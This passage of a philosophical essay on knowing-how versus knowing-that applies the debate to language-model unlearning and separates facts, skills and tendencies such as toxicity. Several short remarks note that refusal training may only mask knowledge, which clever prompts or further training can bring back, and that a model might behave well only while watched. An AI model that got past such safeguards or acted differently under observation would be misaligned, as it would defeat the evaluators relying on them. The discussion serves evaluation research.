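John Koethe charged in 2002 that thinking of a way practically just means knowing how to carry it out. Glick reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Someone who knows how to do something, and whom nothing prevents from doing it, is able to do it. Stanley and Williamson seem to accept this.
2. Suppose that someone could think practically of a way to swim without knowing how to carry it out.
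3. She might then be unable to swim although nothing prevented her, and yet the analysis would count her as knowing how to swim.
4. This contradicts the first premise, so thinking of a way practically must include knowing how to carry it out.

If Koethe is right, the analysis explains know-how by appeal to know-how. Stanley and Williamson could reply that they only claim know-how is a *kind* of factual knowledge, which doesn't require defining it without appeal to know-how. An assassination is a kind of killing, even if nobody can define it as killing plus something else. Glick answers that the analysis would then show too little. Regretting something requires believing that it happened, but that doesn't make regret a kind of belief. Similarly, know-how might always come with some factual knowledge without being a kind of factual knowledge.

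Intellectualists can also give up the first premise, since the core of their analysis doesn't require it. Glick agrees, and thinks Koethe's charge therefore largely fails. But giving up the premise makes it harder to say what the practical way of thinking contributes to successful action.

Noë also objects to Stanley and Williamson's "existence proof" of practical modes of presentation. They argue that a person watching a cyclist and a person who can cycle may know the same proposition, but only the second knows how to cycle, so the two must grasp it differently. Noë calls this circular because it assumes that they know the same proposition, which is the point in dispute. Glick points out that the linguistic argument was meant to establish that point, so the charge of circularity succeeds only if the linguistic argument fails. Noë's other objection is harder to answer. Even if the analysis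 is correct, it keeps Ryle's distinction as one between practical and other ways of knowing a proposition. It therefore does not help settle whether removing statements removes a skill.

Glick himself objects that nobody has explained what a practical way of thinking is. It is natural to say that John would jump into the pond if he thought of the burning man as himself. But suppose Fred has watched someone wiggle his ears and knows that this is a way he could wiggle his own, yet he can't do it. It isn't natural to say that he would manage if he thought about that way of ear-wiggling a little differently.

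A pianist may have a special way of thinking about her finger movements while she plays, and be surprised when she later reads a description of them. Intellectualists also need this way of thinking to be part of what knowing how to play consists in, but she may have it only because she already knows how to play.

### Pavese's program model

Carlotta Pavese answers the charge of mystery with an example from computing. *Practical Senses* (2015) starts from Frege's notion of a sense, a way of picking something out. "The morning star" and "the evening star" pick out Venus in different ways. Similarly, two computer programs can determine the same result by different steps. In operational semantics, computer scientists describe a program's meaning by the steps a machine takes to run it. Pavese (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, replies to people who doubt that practical senses exist by pointing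 out that these meanings are already examples of them.

A machine that can add and repeat but has no operation for multiplying cannot follow the instruction "multiply 6 by 4", even though the instruction correctly describes a task. It can follow "start at 0 and add 6 four times", which breaks the task into steps the machine can carry out and yields 24. A second machine with a multiplication circuit could follow the first instruction directly. Whether an instruction represents a task in a practical way therefore depends on what the system following it can already do.

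Pavese, in *Practical Representation* (2020), uses an electronic keyboard to apply this to bodily movement. Each key is a command that produces one note, so an ordinary keyboard needs four key presses to play four notes. Another keyboard has an extra button that plays two of the notes at once, a third has a button for three, and a fourth has a button for the whole sequence. All four keyboards can play the same tune, but each breaks it down into different commands. Pavese thinks that practice adds buttons of this kind by turning a sequence of movements into a single operation, a process psychologists call chunking. On this model, learning a skill is slow because the learner has to acquire these operations.

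The model provides a reply to Koethe. A keyboard needs no know-how to play a note when someone presses a key. If practical representation rests on elementary operations like this, it does not depend on further know-how. The model also helps with the question of which comes first, because a representation made up of commands the system can execute explains why the system can do the whole task.

However, anyone who represents a task practically in Pavese's sense can perform it, so intellectualists who adopt the model give up the claim that people can know how to do something they cannot do. Critics can also ask why the commands count as knowledge of a fact, since a command to contract a muscle is neither true nor false. Pavese answers that the commands supply a way of thinking about a task, which is one part of a proposition that can be true, namely that this is a way to swim. Neil Levy and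 Ellen Fridland doubt that the motor system's commands are concepts, in which case they could not be parts of a thought in the ordinary sense. Pavese accepts that some practical representations are not conceptual and adds them to the theory. The resulting account of skill is plausible, but it relies mostly on practical representations, which no longer look much like facts that someone knows.

### The pianist and the ski instructor

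Stanley and Williamson offered two cases to separate know-how from ability. A master pianist who loses both arms can no longer play, but she still seems to know how. A ski instructor knows how to perform a certain jump but can't perform it. If these descriptions are right, know-how is not an ability, and Ryle's main alternative to treating know-how as knowledge of facts fails.

Noë replies that a person may be unable to play because she lacks the ability, or because she has it but lacks something needed to use it. A pianist with no piano in the house still has the ability, and at first we think the same of the injured pianist. As the years pass, it becomes less plausible that she still knows how to play, even if she remains an excellent judge of other people's playing. Noë adds that after an amputation the brain areas that served the hand reorganize, which may destroy the physical basis of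 the skill.

Whether the instructor knows how to do the jumps depends on her history. If she used to do them and is now too old or injured, she is like the pianist. If she never could, she knows how the jumps are done, which Noë agrees is knowledge of facts, but she doesn't know how to do them.

Glick develops the point by comparing two people in their eighties. One is a woman who once did triple back flips on skis and remembers everything she ever knew about them. The other is a man who has read widely on the technique but has never skied. Neither can do the trick now, and both know many truths about it. If the woman still has practical knowledge that the man lacks, intellectualists should be able to say what that knowledge now disposes her to do. Glick finds no answer in Stanley and Williamson, and it is difficult to think of one that doesn't appeal to ability.

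Newer intellectualists such as Pavese and Yuri Cath accept a link between know-how and ability, so the cases no longer divide the two camps. A case from Katherine Hawley gives intellectualists better support. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking does it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she absent-mindedly taps on the cigarette packet, and the tapping annoys him. She reliably annoys him when she tries to, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him. She seems to lack knowledge of a fact, namely that the tapping is what annoys him. Ryle's followers can say instead that she lacks the ability to annoy Joe intentionally. Intellectualists such as Pavese then argue that doing something intentionally depends on knowing how one's actions bring it about, which is again knowledge of a fact.

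### Evidence from French, Italian and Russian

The linguistic argument relies on English, but some other languages can express knowing how without a word for "how". A French speaker says *Marie sait nager* and an Italian *Maria sa nuotare*, both literally "Marie knows to swim". Ian Rumfitt concluded in 2003 that Stanley and Williamson had overstated their case. Stanley replied that these sentences contain an unspoken "how", but that reply doesn't work for Russian, which has a separate verb, *umet'*, for knowing how to do something. The verb takes an infinitive and never a question or a clause beginning with "that".

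Intellectualists' second reply concerns translation. If a Russian sentence with *umet'* correctly translates as "Marie knows how to swim", the two sentences are true in the same circumstances. So if the English sentence is true only when Marie knows a certain fact, the Russian one is too, whatever its grammar.

The case depends on "knows how" having one relevant meaning in English, and critics argue that it has two. An Italian speaker can say that Mario *sa come nuotare* ("knows how to swim") but deny that he *sa nuotare*, which leaves out the word for "how". Russian speakers can say, without contradicting themselves, that John knows how to play the piano but doesn't *umet'* play it. The critics conclude that English uses the same words for two states, only one of which is knowledge of an answer to a question.

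Intellectualists reply that the version with "how" can be about people in general. John may know how one plays the piano without knowing how he himself could play it. The Russian sentence makes sense on that reading, and the question "how could I play?" may still have an answer known only to people who can play in the sense of *umet'*. This reply shows that the foreign sentences are compatible with intellectualism, but not that they support it. A linguist who began with Russian would probably not have come up with the theory, so the linguistic argument is weaker than it looked from English alone.

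### Skill as a disposition to know

In their later paper *Skill* (2017), Stanley and Williamson turn from the phrase "knows how" to skill itself. They propose that being skilled at an activity is being disposed to form the knowledge suited to guiding it. A skilled tennis player is disposed to know, during a rally, where to put the racket. On this account, a skill is a standing disposition, and the knowledge it produces changes from moment to moment.

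They hold that a skill shows itself directly in states of knowledge and indirectly in the actions that this knowledge guides. In cricket, for example, the ball may travel at 160 kilometres an hour and change course when it bounces. Research has found that expert batsmen use the movement of the bowler's arm, before the ball is released, to help work out where it will go. Novices pick up less from the same movement, and even skilled and elite players differ. The expert therefore knows something sooner about where the ball will go, and plays a better stroke because of it.

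The account avoids several objections to the older theory. Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts respond fluently to new situations and so can't be following rules. Stanley and Williamson agree that experts aren't following rules but deny that all reasons for acting are rules. A good conversationalist, for example, has no formula for when to speak, but she knows at one moment that she should speak now and a minute later that she should stop. The account also allows for degrees of skill, since a person can become disposed to know the relevant facts faster, to know more of them, or to know better ones. And it explains why strength is not a skill. Someone who lifts 150 pounds may be no more skilled than someone who lifts 100 with the same technique, because both know equally well how to grip the bar and when to use full force.

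Skill, on this account, is a disposition to know. If it were defined as being skilled at acquiring knowledge, a further skill would be needed to explain the first one, and so on. Fragile glass is disposed to break without being skilled at breaking, and on this account a disposition to know can be equally basic.

Stanley and Williamson's account also applies to Weatherson's puzzle solver, Bob. He knows the general fact about restating such puzzles but fails to form the specific knowledge that restating *this* puzzle would help, so on their account he lacks some skill. But this also shows how far they have moved, because Bob lacks a disposition, and they say that a skill is not a state of knowledge. They call their view intellectualist because the disposition is *to know*, and knowledge guides every skilled act. Ryle also thought that skills were dispositions with many kinds of exercise, so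 he would have objected mainly to the claim about guidance.

### Facts as dispositions

Robert Stalnaker brings the two sides together from the opposite direction, by holding that believing a fact is itself a matter of dispositions. Roughly, to believe that the ice is thin is to be disposed to act in ways that would serve one's purposes if the ice were thin. A person who believes it will keep to the edge if she wants to stay dry, and may head for the middle if she wants to test a rescue suit. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, had already blamed resistance to intellectualism on the assumption that knowing a fact is purely contemplative.

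If this is right, knowledge of facts is already practical and needs no added mechanism to connect it to action. Stanley and Williamson acknowledge this consequence in a note, where they mention Stalnaker's argument that, on a plausible view of factual knowledge, a theory like theirs isn't intellectualism in Ryle's sense. Ryle's example of the skater who doubts the ice relies on much the same idea of belief.

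Facts and skills may still differ in how widely they apply. Knowing that the ice is thin can affect how someone skates, what she tells a neighbour and whether she drives a car across the lake. Skill at skating mostly affects skating. A fact can serve almost any purpose, a wider range than a skill serves. On this view, both are dispositions and one is broader than the other, which allows for cases in between.

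### One kind of target, in a form that is hard to reach

Intellectualism implies that unlearning a skill means removing knowledge of facts. A developer who wanted a model to lose the skill of breaking into networks would be trying to remove its knowledge of certain truths, including ones of the form "this is a way in". In principle, the methods that remove a fact such as an author's father's profession should also work on the skill. This applies only to what a model knows how to do. A model may know how to write an insult and never write one unasked, and intellectualism doesn't explain why some models do.

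Intellectualists would expect a skill to be hard to unlearn because the model knows the relevant facts in a practical form. A forget set made of manuals and quiz questions contains those facts as a bystander would know them. Training on it could leave the model unable to describe the skill but still able to use it. An intellectualist would therefore build the forget set from examples of the skill in use, such as working attack code. If a model failed the quiz but could still do the task, Ryle's followers would say that the developer had wrongly targeted facts instead of dispositions, while an intellectualist would say that the developer had removed the right fact in only one of its forms.

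Pavese's keyboard example suggests why the practical form might be hard to remove. If someone removes the button that plays four notes at once, the keyboard can still play the tune one key at a time. Disabling the keys would prevent that, but it would ruin every other tune that uses them. Breaking into a network similarly uses skills that a developer would want the model to keep, such as reading code, noticing a missing check and writing a loop. A model that had lost only a practised routine might rebuild it from those skills. A model can sometimes recover a deleted fact too, by inferring it from facts it still has.

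*Skill* adds a further difficulty, which is that much of the knowledge that guides a skilled act doesn't exist until the situation arises. If a model is given a new program that fails to check the length of a password, no training text states that fact, so no forget set can contain it. The developer would have to stop the model from working it out. To check for partial success, testers could ask the unlearned model to find the flaw in an unfamiliar program, and separately ask it to write the attack. If it still finds flaws reliably but no longer writes attacks, the unlearning has probably blocked the act and left much of the knowledge that guides it.

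Stalnaker's view makes the test for facts more demanding too. If knowing a fact is a disposition that can show up in many kinds of behaviour, a model that fails to answer a question about an author's father may still retain the fact that he was a florist. Testers would also have to check whether the fact affects the biography the model writes, the mistakes it corrects in someone else's account, or its guess about where the author worked as a child.

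## The case that toxicity is a tendency and not a form of knowledge

Intellectualists and followers of Ryle disagree about what knowing how to insult people consists of, but neither side thinks that someone who knows how must do it. Imagine two colleagues who know the same facts about insults and are equally good at making up new ones. One abuses anybody who crosses him, and the other is always polite. Since they differ in abusiveness but not in knowledge or skill, being abusive is neither knowing a fact nor knowing how to do something, whichever side is right about know-how.

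The abusive colleague may know as well as the polite one that insults hurt, and that may be why he insults people. So the difference between them need not be a fact that only the polite one knows, as an intellectualist might suggest. Abuse also takes little knowledge, since a person who knows only a few swear words can be abusive.

On this third view, toxicity is a tendency, something a speaker is inclined to do without being asked. A developer who removes it from a model need not remove any of the model's knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they suggest that leaving text out of training prevents knowledge better than it prevents propensities (tendencies).

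### What a person can do and what he tends to do

Ryle counts knowledge of facts as dispositional, like skill, so he is not contrasting facts with dispositions. In the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, he explains that when we ascribe a disposition to someone, we are saying what to expect of him. If we say that a sleeping man knows French, we mean that when awake and sober he will cope with most of the French he meets. We are not reporting anything going on in him as he sleeps. Ryle adds that calling a word dispositional tells us little more than that it doesn't report an event. Hobbies, phobias and skills are all dispositions, and they have little else in common.

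The relevant distinction is between capacities and tendencies. Roughly, saying that something can happen means we can't rule it out, and saying that it tends to happen means it is likely. A dog that tends to howl at the moon can howl, but a dog that can howl may never do it. Ryle notes that we even have different words for pretenders, calling someone who fakes a skill a charlatan and someone who fakes good motives a hypocrite.

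Ryle classes "know" as a capacity verb and "believe" as a tendency verb. To know something is to be equipped to get it right. A belief, like a habit or a loyalty, can be obstinate, blind or contagious, but none of these words fits knowledge. We ask how a person knows something but why he believes it, much as we ask how he ties a knot but why he always ties the wrong one. Longworth (2025), in *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, finds this separation of knowledge from belief in Ryle's work from the early 1930s to 1974. By 1949, on Longworth's reading, Ryle took factual knowledge to be a capacity to act and react in the light of what one knows. Whether a person acts on that knowledge depends on something else. A skater who knows the ice is thin will keep to the edge if he also cares whether it is thin.

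Ryle therefore groups facts with skills and separates both from an inclination to abuse people. Small notes that *The Concept of Mind* discusses intelligence and motives in separate chapters, and that people can act skilfully from bad motives.

Ryle's distinction between knowledge and belief must be applied to language models with some care, because it depends partly on truth. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, imagine a man called Dorian whom anonymous forum posts falsely accuse of fraud. A model trained on the posts repeats the accusation when users ask about him. The model can't *know* that Dorian is a fraudster, since he isn't one, so Ryle would have to class the accusation as a tendency. The same model also says, correctly, that Dorian is a skilled gardener. There is no obvious reason for training to store the two statements differently,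 and the same unlearning method could target either. For unlearning, it makes more sense to group true and false statements together and contrast both with an inclination to be abusive.

"Tendency" may also be too strong a word for what many models do. In the tests by Gehman and colleagues, 48% of harmless openings led GPT-2 to produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of being toxic, that chance would be just under 3%, or about 8% for toxic openings, so toxicity would be unlikely on any one attempt. Ryle's word "liability" fits such cases better. Anyone who can spell can also misspell, but misspelling is not a second competence. A liability to insult people is likewise no more a form of knowledge than a tendency is, so the third view still holds. But if toxicity is a liability, a developer has to decide what rate of insults would count as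 success.

The gap between 3% and 8% illustrates that tendencies depend on conditions. Ryle's soldier marches on duty but not when he is home on leave. Similarly, a model may continue abusive text with more abuse but rarely produce any otherwise, so a test that used only friendly openings would miss most of its abuse.

### Showing a skill by not using it

Aristotle drew a similar distinction long before Ryle, between skills and virtues. Stanley and Williamson, who take a skill to be a disposition to know, mention it in their paper *Skill*. A person can show a skill by choosing not to use it in the normal way. For example, only a very good player can lose on purpose without anyone noticing. But someone who decides not to give money to a pauper doesn't show the virtue of generosity by doing so.

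By this test, toxicity belongs with virtues and vices. A good satirist can show her skill by deliberately writing a feeble verse about a friend, but being kind doesn't show that someone is abusive.

Tests for skills and tests for tendencies can also be fooled in different ways. A player may lose on purpose, so a bad performance does not prove that the skill is missing. A test for a tendency has to guard against Ryle's hypocrite, who behaves well while people are watching.

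Stanley and Williamson also stress that virtues need skills. Tact, for example, takes skill in dealing with people. This matters for unlearning because it means politeness depends on knowledge. A speaker who doesn't know that a word is a slur may use it innocently. If a developer deleted every fact about slurs from a model, the model might well give more offence, because it could no longer identify which words to avoid.

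Ryle returned to the subject in a later essay about why it sounds ridiculous to say that one has forgotten the difference between right and wrong. *‘An Inculcated Caring’* (2022), a chapter on this essay, explains that he saw moral knowledge as a third kind of knowledge, which cannot be reduced to knowing facts or knowing how. It includes caring about such things as telling the truth. According to the blog Ars Docendi, Ryle denied that it is a skill partly because skills get worse with disuse and conscience does not. He also thought that becoming less conscientious changes the man himself, whereas forgetting a date or letting his Latin get rusty leaves him less well equipped.

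"Unlearning" therefore suits facts and skills better than it suits toxicity. The polite colleague doesn't lack any knowledge or skill that the abusive one has. If Ryle is right, the abusive one may be missing something, and a developer who made a model less toxic would be teaching it as much as making it unlearn. But Ryle's explanation is disputed. McGrath (2015), in *Forgetting the difference between right and wrong*, criticizes it along with several others and defends a new one. It is also unclear whether a language model can care about anything. The comparison doesn't require that, since a stable pattern of civil replies would already be a change in how the model tends to behave rather than a gap in what it knows.

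### A slur, a verse and an unprompted insult

Suppose a model can name a slur for a certain group, can write an insulting verse about a landlord on request, and occasionally insults users who only asked for a train time. A developer might want to remove any one of these and keep the other two.

A model that no longer knew that a certain word is a slur for a particular group could not supply the word, pick it out of a list or explain why a character in a novel took offence at it. Declining to print the word does not show that the model has lost this knowledge, because a model that says it won't repeat such a slur has classified the word correctly. Stanley and Williamson give a similar example of a vase in a crate marked "Handle with care", where the label is a sign that the vase is fragile even though nothing has broken.

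A model that had lost the skill would try to write the verse and produce lines that don't scan or don't sting. A refusal would not show that the skill was gone, so testers need a way to tell an attempt from a refusal or an evasion. Harding and Sharadin propose one in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They say a model can do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries", where "tries" means only that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task.

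Harding and Sharadin's test for trying is to vary the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the first question right but fails when the number changes, so it was not adding. For the verse, the jibes should change if the landlord is vain instead of stingy, but keep the same target if the user only rewords the request. This test is looser than the one for addition, because almost any rewording will change a poem somewhere. Harding and Sharadin admit that their test is too coarse for some tasks and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

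If the model lost the tendency, it would stop insulting travellers, or do so only as rarely as the developer had decided it should. This would have to hold across the range of real conversations, including ones in which users are rude first. The model could still name the slur and write the verse, and it would score the same as before on a quiz about offensive language.

A model's tendencies are not completely independent of its abilities, because it cannot tend to do what it cannot do at all. A developer could therefore stop the insults by leaving the model unable to produce any rude word, but that would also prevent it from helping a moderator sort complaints or a novelist write a quarrel. Removing only its skill at verse would not be enough, because a model can write crude insults without being able to write verse.

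### Glass in packing

Whichever of the three a developer is trying to remove, the loss can be real or merely apparent. Philosophers call a disposition masked when it is present but something keeps it from showing. In the standard example, someone packs a fragile glass in hard material. The glass would not break if struck, but as Stanley and Williamson say, it is still fragile. It would break as easily as ever once the packing was removed, and making it less fragile would require changing the glass itself.

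Suppression is like packing the glass, and removal is like changing it. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to a filter that catches every harmful output before a user sees it. The system of model and filter can't produce hate speech, and neither can the model as long as it runs behind that filter. But the model keeps its general ability, which the filter masks. The same goes for facts and tendencies, which gives six cases:

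| Target | Suppression | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact:** a certain word is a slur | The model won't say or explain the word, but still has the information and may use it in refusing | The model can't supply, recognize or explain the word, and would have to learn it again |
| **Skill:** writing insulting verse on request | The model refuses, or a filter blocks the verse; a way round either brings back good verse | The model makes real attempts and they are bad, however the user words the request |
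| **Tendency:** insulting users unprompted | The model still produces insults, but a filter catches them, or an instruction holds them back for now | The model doesn't insult users even without the filter or the instruction, though it may still do so on request |

The table helps explain why people confuse the two questions. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse all questions about a certain virus. If the training works thoroughly, the same change in the weights removes the model's tendency to answer such questions and suppresses the facts about the virus, which are still available to anyone who gets past the refusals. So saying that a method "only changes behaviour" may be a serious criticism if the target was dangerous biology, and no criticism if it was rudeness.

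Aslam and colleagues offer a different classification, which ranks three modes of forgetting from strongest to weakest:

- The system never learns something, or loses it through exact unlearning. The developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion did something like this when it took explicit images out of the training data and trained version 2.0 from scratch.
- The system forgets something imperfectly, as in approximate unlearning, and traces may resurface.
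- The system knows something but does not act on it. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, for example, had learned from public code, and the company added a filter to block exact copies. Aslam and colleagues call this suppression and say that it isn't strictly forgetting.

By "knowing" they mean only that a system has encoded something so that it can reproduce it or act on it under suitable conditions. This makes knowledge a capacity, much as Ryle does. Their ranking is sensible for facts. They draw a comparison with a state that collects records of its citizens' movements and promises never to use them. Citizens can still object to the state having the records at all, and a patient could likewise object to a model having encoded her medical history.

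The ranking of modes of forgetting doesn't carry over to toxicity. Someone who knows every insult and never uses one is polite, so for a tendency, the weakest mode, in which a model doesn't act on what it knows, can describe complete success. It can also describe failure, because if a filter catches a model's insults, the model will seem to users not to act on what it knows. Aslam and colleagues put measures against hate speech and leaks of private information in this mode, and they worry that clever prompts can get past both. That worry is well founded for private information. If a user has to work hard to extract an insult, the model still has the skill, but that alone doesn't show that it is inclined to use it.

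A model produces hate speech much less often after reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older form of preference training. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training leaves the model's ability to produce it intact and changes how often the model tries. The training adjusts the weights relatively little and penalizes large departures from the original model, and both further training and clever prompts can bring the hate speech back. Harding and Sharadin add that testers should often report how likely a model is to try, as well as whether it can succeed.

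Further training is a harder case than the packed glass. A filter is a separate program, so we can tell it apart from the model as easily as we can tell packing from a glass. Further training changes the same weights that produced the hate speech. It might reduce the inclination itself, or it might add a second inclination that usually overrides the first, as when a person bites her tongue. The rate of insults in ordinary use could be the same either way.

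### When both come down to probabilities

The best objection to the third view is that a language model's abilities are not separate from its inclinations, because everything it does follows from its next-token probabilities. Its ability to write an insulting verse and its tendency to insult people both consist in insults being probable after certain inputs, though the inputs differ. If so, a skill at insulting verse is just a tendency to write it when asked.

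Harding and Sharadin give this objection some support. For a model that only produces text, they measure how open an action is to the model by the probability that it will produce outputs that count as performing the action.

The objection is right that both properties depend on the same probabilities. They depend on them in different ways, however. Leaving out the condition about trying, we could write them like this for a model with weights $w$:

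$$\text{tendency} = \text{average over ordinary inputs } x \text{ of } P_w(\text{an insult} \mid x)$$

$$\text{ability} = \max_{b} \ \Big[\text{average over requests } r \text{ of } P_w(\text{a good verse that fits } r \mid b(r))\Big]$$

Here $b$ is a way of putting the request to the model, and the maximum is over all such ways, so ability is the score for the one that works best. A polite model might score 0.95 for ability and 0.0001 for tendency. A broken model that prints the same insult whatever anyone types has a tendency of 1 but an ability close to 0, because its output almost never fits the request. Ability and tendency are therefore different measures, since each can be high while the other is low, even though both can be calculated from the model's full set of probabilities.

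Harding and Sharadin use an imaginary program called UNIFORM to show why a model isn't able to do something just because the output has some probability. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its probability of producing any particular 20-token insult is about 1 in $10^{94}$. UNIFORM could produce the insult, but nobody would say that it is able to insult people. A skilled model's probabilities change with the request in the right way.

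The tendency and the ability also belong to different things. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the function that turns a text into a score for each possible next token. They treat the procedure that then picks a token as one of the conditions under which the model runs. Suppose a model gives an insulting reply a probability of 0.2 and a polite one 0.8. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which favours the likelier reply. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which reduces the chance of the insult to about 0.06. If the procedure always picks the likelier reply, the chance is zero. The weights are the same in every case, so the tendency belongs to the model under particular settings. The ability belongs to the model itself, because it requires only that *some* conditions bring it out.

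The objection is stronger in the extreme case. Harding and Sharadin imagine training that works perfectly, so that no prompt can get hate speech out of the model. Both numbers would then be zero. We can still say that a person who would never insult anybody could do so if she chose to, but it is hard to see what choosing would be for a model, apart from producing the output. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say the training had removed the ability. Their own definition may not give that result, because the model might still succeed if it tried. They can fix this by requiring that some action leading to success be open to the model. But they measure openness by probability, so a model that would never produce hate speech would then count as unable to produce it.

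Asking this perfectly polite model for insults would not distinguish it from one that had truly lost the skill, even though its weights might still contain most of what it needs to write them. Harding and Sharadin suggest an indirect check much like the relearning test, since a model that needs very little further training to do something probably had the ability already. Drawing the distinction this way means giving up part of Ryle's account. Ryle held that statements about dispositions do not report a hidden state, and he mocked people who wanted something hidden to be going on whenever a man knows French. But the difference between a skill that training has removed and a skill that training has made impossible to elicit can only be a difference in the model's weights.

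## What an experiment could show about a difference in kind

Researchers can measure and change a model's weights, but it isn't obvious how a measurement could settle a dispute about kinds of knowledge. Philosophers have already tried to settle this dispute with evidence from the human brain, above all from a patient known as HM. When he was 27, surgeons treated his severe epilepsy by removing the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he could not form new memories of facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day the task seemed completely new to him.

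### The argument from two memory systems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that philosophers have built on this case:

1. The brain's procedural system, which improves with practice, is distinct from its declarative system, which stores facts that people can state.
2. The procedural system alone encodes knowledge of how to make a movement.
3. The declarative system alone encodes knowledge of facts.
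4. So some know-how does not require knowledge of facts.

HM's case supports only the first premise. The other two link brain systems to kinds of knowledge, and intellectualists dispute both.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue against the second premise. HM could do the task only after someone explained it to him again each day, so he was using facts he had just heard and would soon forget. They also cite an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park, who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose use nobody could work out by looking. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only if they got fresh instructions every day. We would not call someone a skilled tennis player if she had to be told before each match what a racket is for.

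This reply shows that HM lacked a complete skill, but it doesn't explain his progress. He did the task better on the third day than on the first, although what he knew about it hadn't changed. Stanley and Krakauer attribute this progress to "motor acuity", the growing smoothness and precision of a movement that a person has already chosen. They deny that this is knowledge, and compare it to getting better at seeing which way a line tilts. They also deny that acuity alone is a skill, because a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose, whereas people's movements adapt to a distortion like the mirror even when they intend otherwise. Van Dijk and Bongers (2013), in *Knowledge and skill*, object that this argument itself treats knowledge and skill as separate things. The disagreement is now about whether acuity is part of knowing how, which can't be settled from HM's tracings.

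Critics can weaken the second premise to say only that know-how includes something besides declarative knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept this weaker premise. Yuri Cath replies that the procedural part may be needed for know-how without being part of it, just as a singer needs working lungs but her lungs are not part of what she knows. Carlotta Pavese treats the procedural part as belonging to the practical form in which a person knows a fact. If Pavese is right, the third premise is false, and a single piece of factual knowledge could depend on both systems.

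Stanley and Krakauer reject the third premise for a different reason. A punch-drunk boxer may be unable to describe how he fights left-handers, but he can swing his fists and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw". If that counts as stating a fact, much supposedly unstatable know-how can be stated. If it doesn't, some ordinary factual knowledge can't be stated either, such as a person's knowledge that *this* unfamiliar object is partly hidden. But the boxer's demonstration may show only part of his method, so it is doubtful that "this" picks out everything he knows.

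### What carries over to language models

HM's case is relevant to language models because the skills spared in amnesia are not limited to movement. According to *Learning to remember* (2014), researchers later found intact skills in amnesic patients across a wide range of perceptual and cognitive tasks. In *The Facilitation of Cognitive Procedures is not Dependent on Maintenance of Declarative Memory Elements* (2026), people practised sorting examples into categories. They later compared new members of those categories faster and more accurately, even when they could not recall the category's name.

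Researchers can copy the method of brain lesion studies by damaging a model and comparing what it loses with what it keeps. The anatomy does not carry over, because a model has no hippocampus and pretraining stores facts and skills in the same weights by the same procedure.

The reply about instructions applies here too, because a prompt can supply facts that a model lacks, as Milner's explanations did for HM. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the rules of a card game, and a tester then pastes the rules into the prompt. If the model plays well, it has kept its skill at applying such rules, but this would not show that the unlearning had failed, because the tester supplied the facts.

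HM's case also can't establish whether toxicity is a skill or a tendency. *Procedural Learning in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Dementia* (2020) classifies both skill learning and habit learning as procedural memory. A model that lost facts but stayed toxic would fit the division between declarative and procedural memory either way.

### Whether a model knows anything

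The dispute about knowledge applies to language models only if they know something, and whether they do depends largely on how demanding the definition of knowledge is. Stanley and Krakauer's minimal definition says that knowledge is at least a state that has a proposition as its content and is suitable for guiding action. They don't require that the knower can put the proposition into words. A model could meet this condition if something inside it represents that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and affects what it writes about trips to the tower.

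Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit models with "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform tasks across many subjects with answers that are often roughly true and relevant. They contrast this with "worldly" knowledge, which a person has by using a mental model of how things behave. They asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they wrote "sphere" and "cube" instead, it was wrong eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were as text. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but the example still illustrates the distinction. Yildirim and Paul also think that models could gain some worldly knowledge, because a network too small to memorize its training text must compress it, and one way to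 compress it is to recover how the world works.

Instrumental knowledge is a poor starting point for comparing facts with skills because it defines all of a model's knowledge by its abilities. Adopting this definition means assuming from the start that a model's knowledge of facts is a capacity.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, offers a definition that says more about a model's insides. It comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who described "tacit knowledge" as lying between merely behaving as if one followed a rule and having the rule written down somewhere. Take a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if it meets three conditions:

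- Its inputs and outputs have meanings.
- One internal mechanism produces the answer "Paris" for all the different sentences about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorized each sentence separately would fail this condition.
- The sentences about the tower have something in common, as the network represents them, that sends them all to that mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition, because they represent a word differently in different contexts. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns of activity, which need not have any part in common. Budding relaxes the condition so that similar representations are enough. For the condition about a common mechanism, Budding relies on experiments in which editing a model's weights changed its answers to reworded questions as well as to the original ones. Budding calls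 this evidence preliminary and leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

Davies's definition implies a test for unlearning. If a developer has removed the mechanism for a fact, every answer that depends on the fact should change, however the user words the question. But having one mechanism behind many answers isn't enough to make something knowledge. A model might have one mechanism that makes its replies ruder on every subject, and that mechanism need not represent any fact.

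### A model that acts well for the wrong reasons

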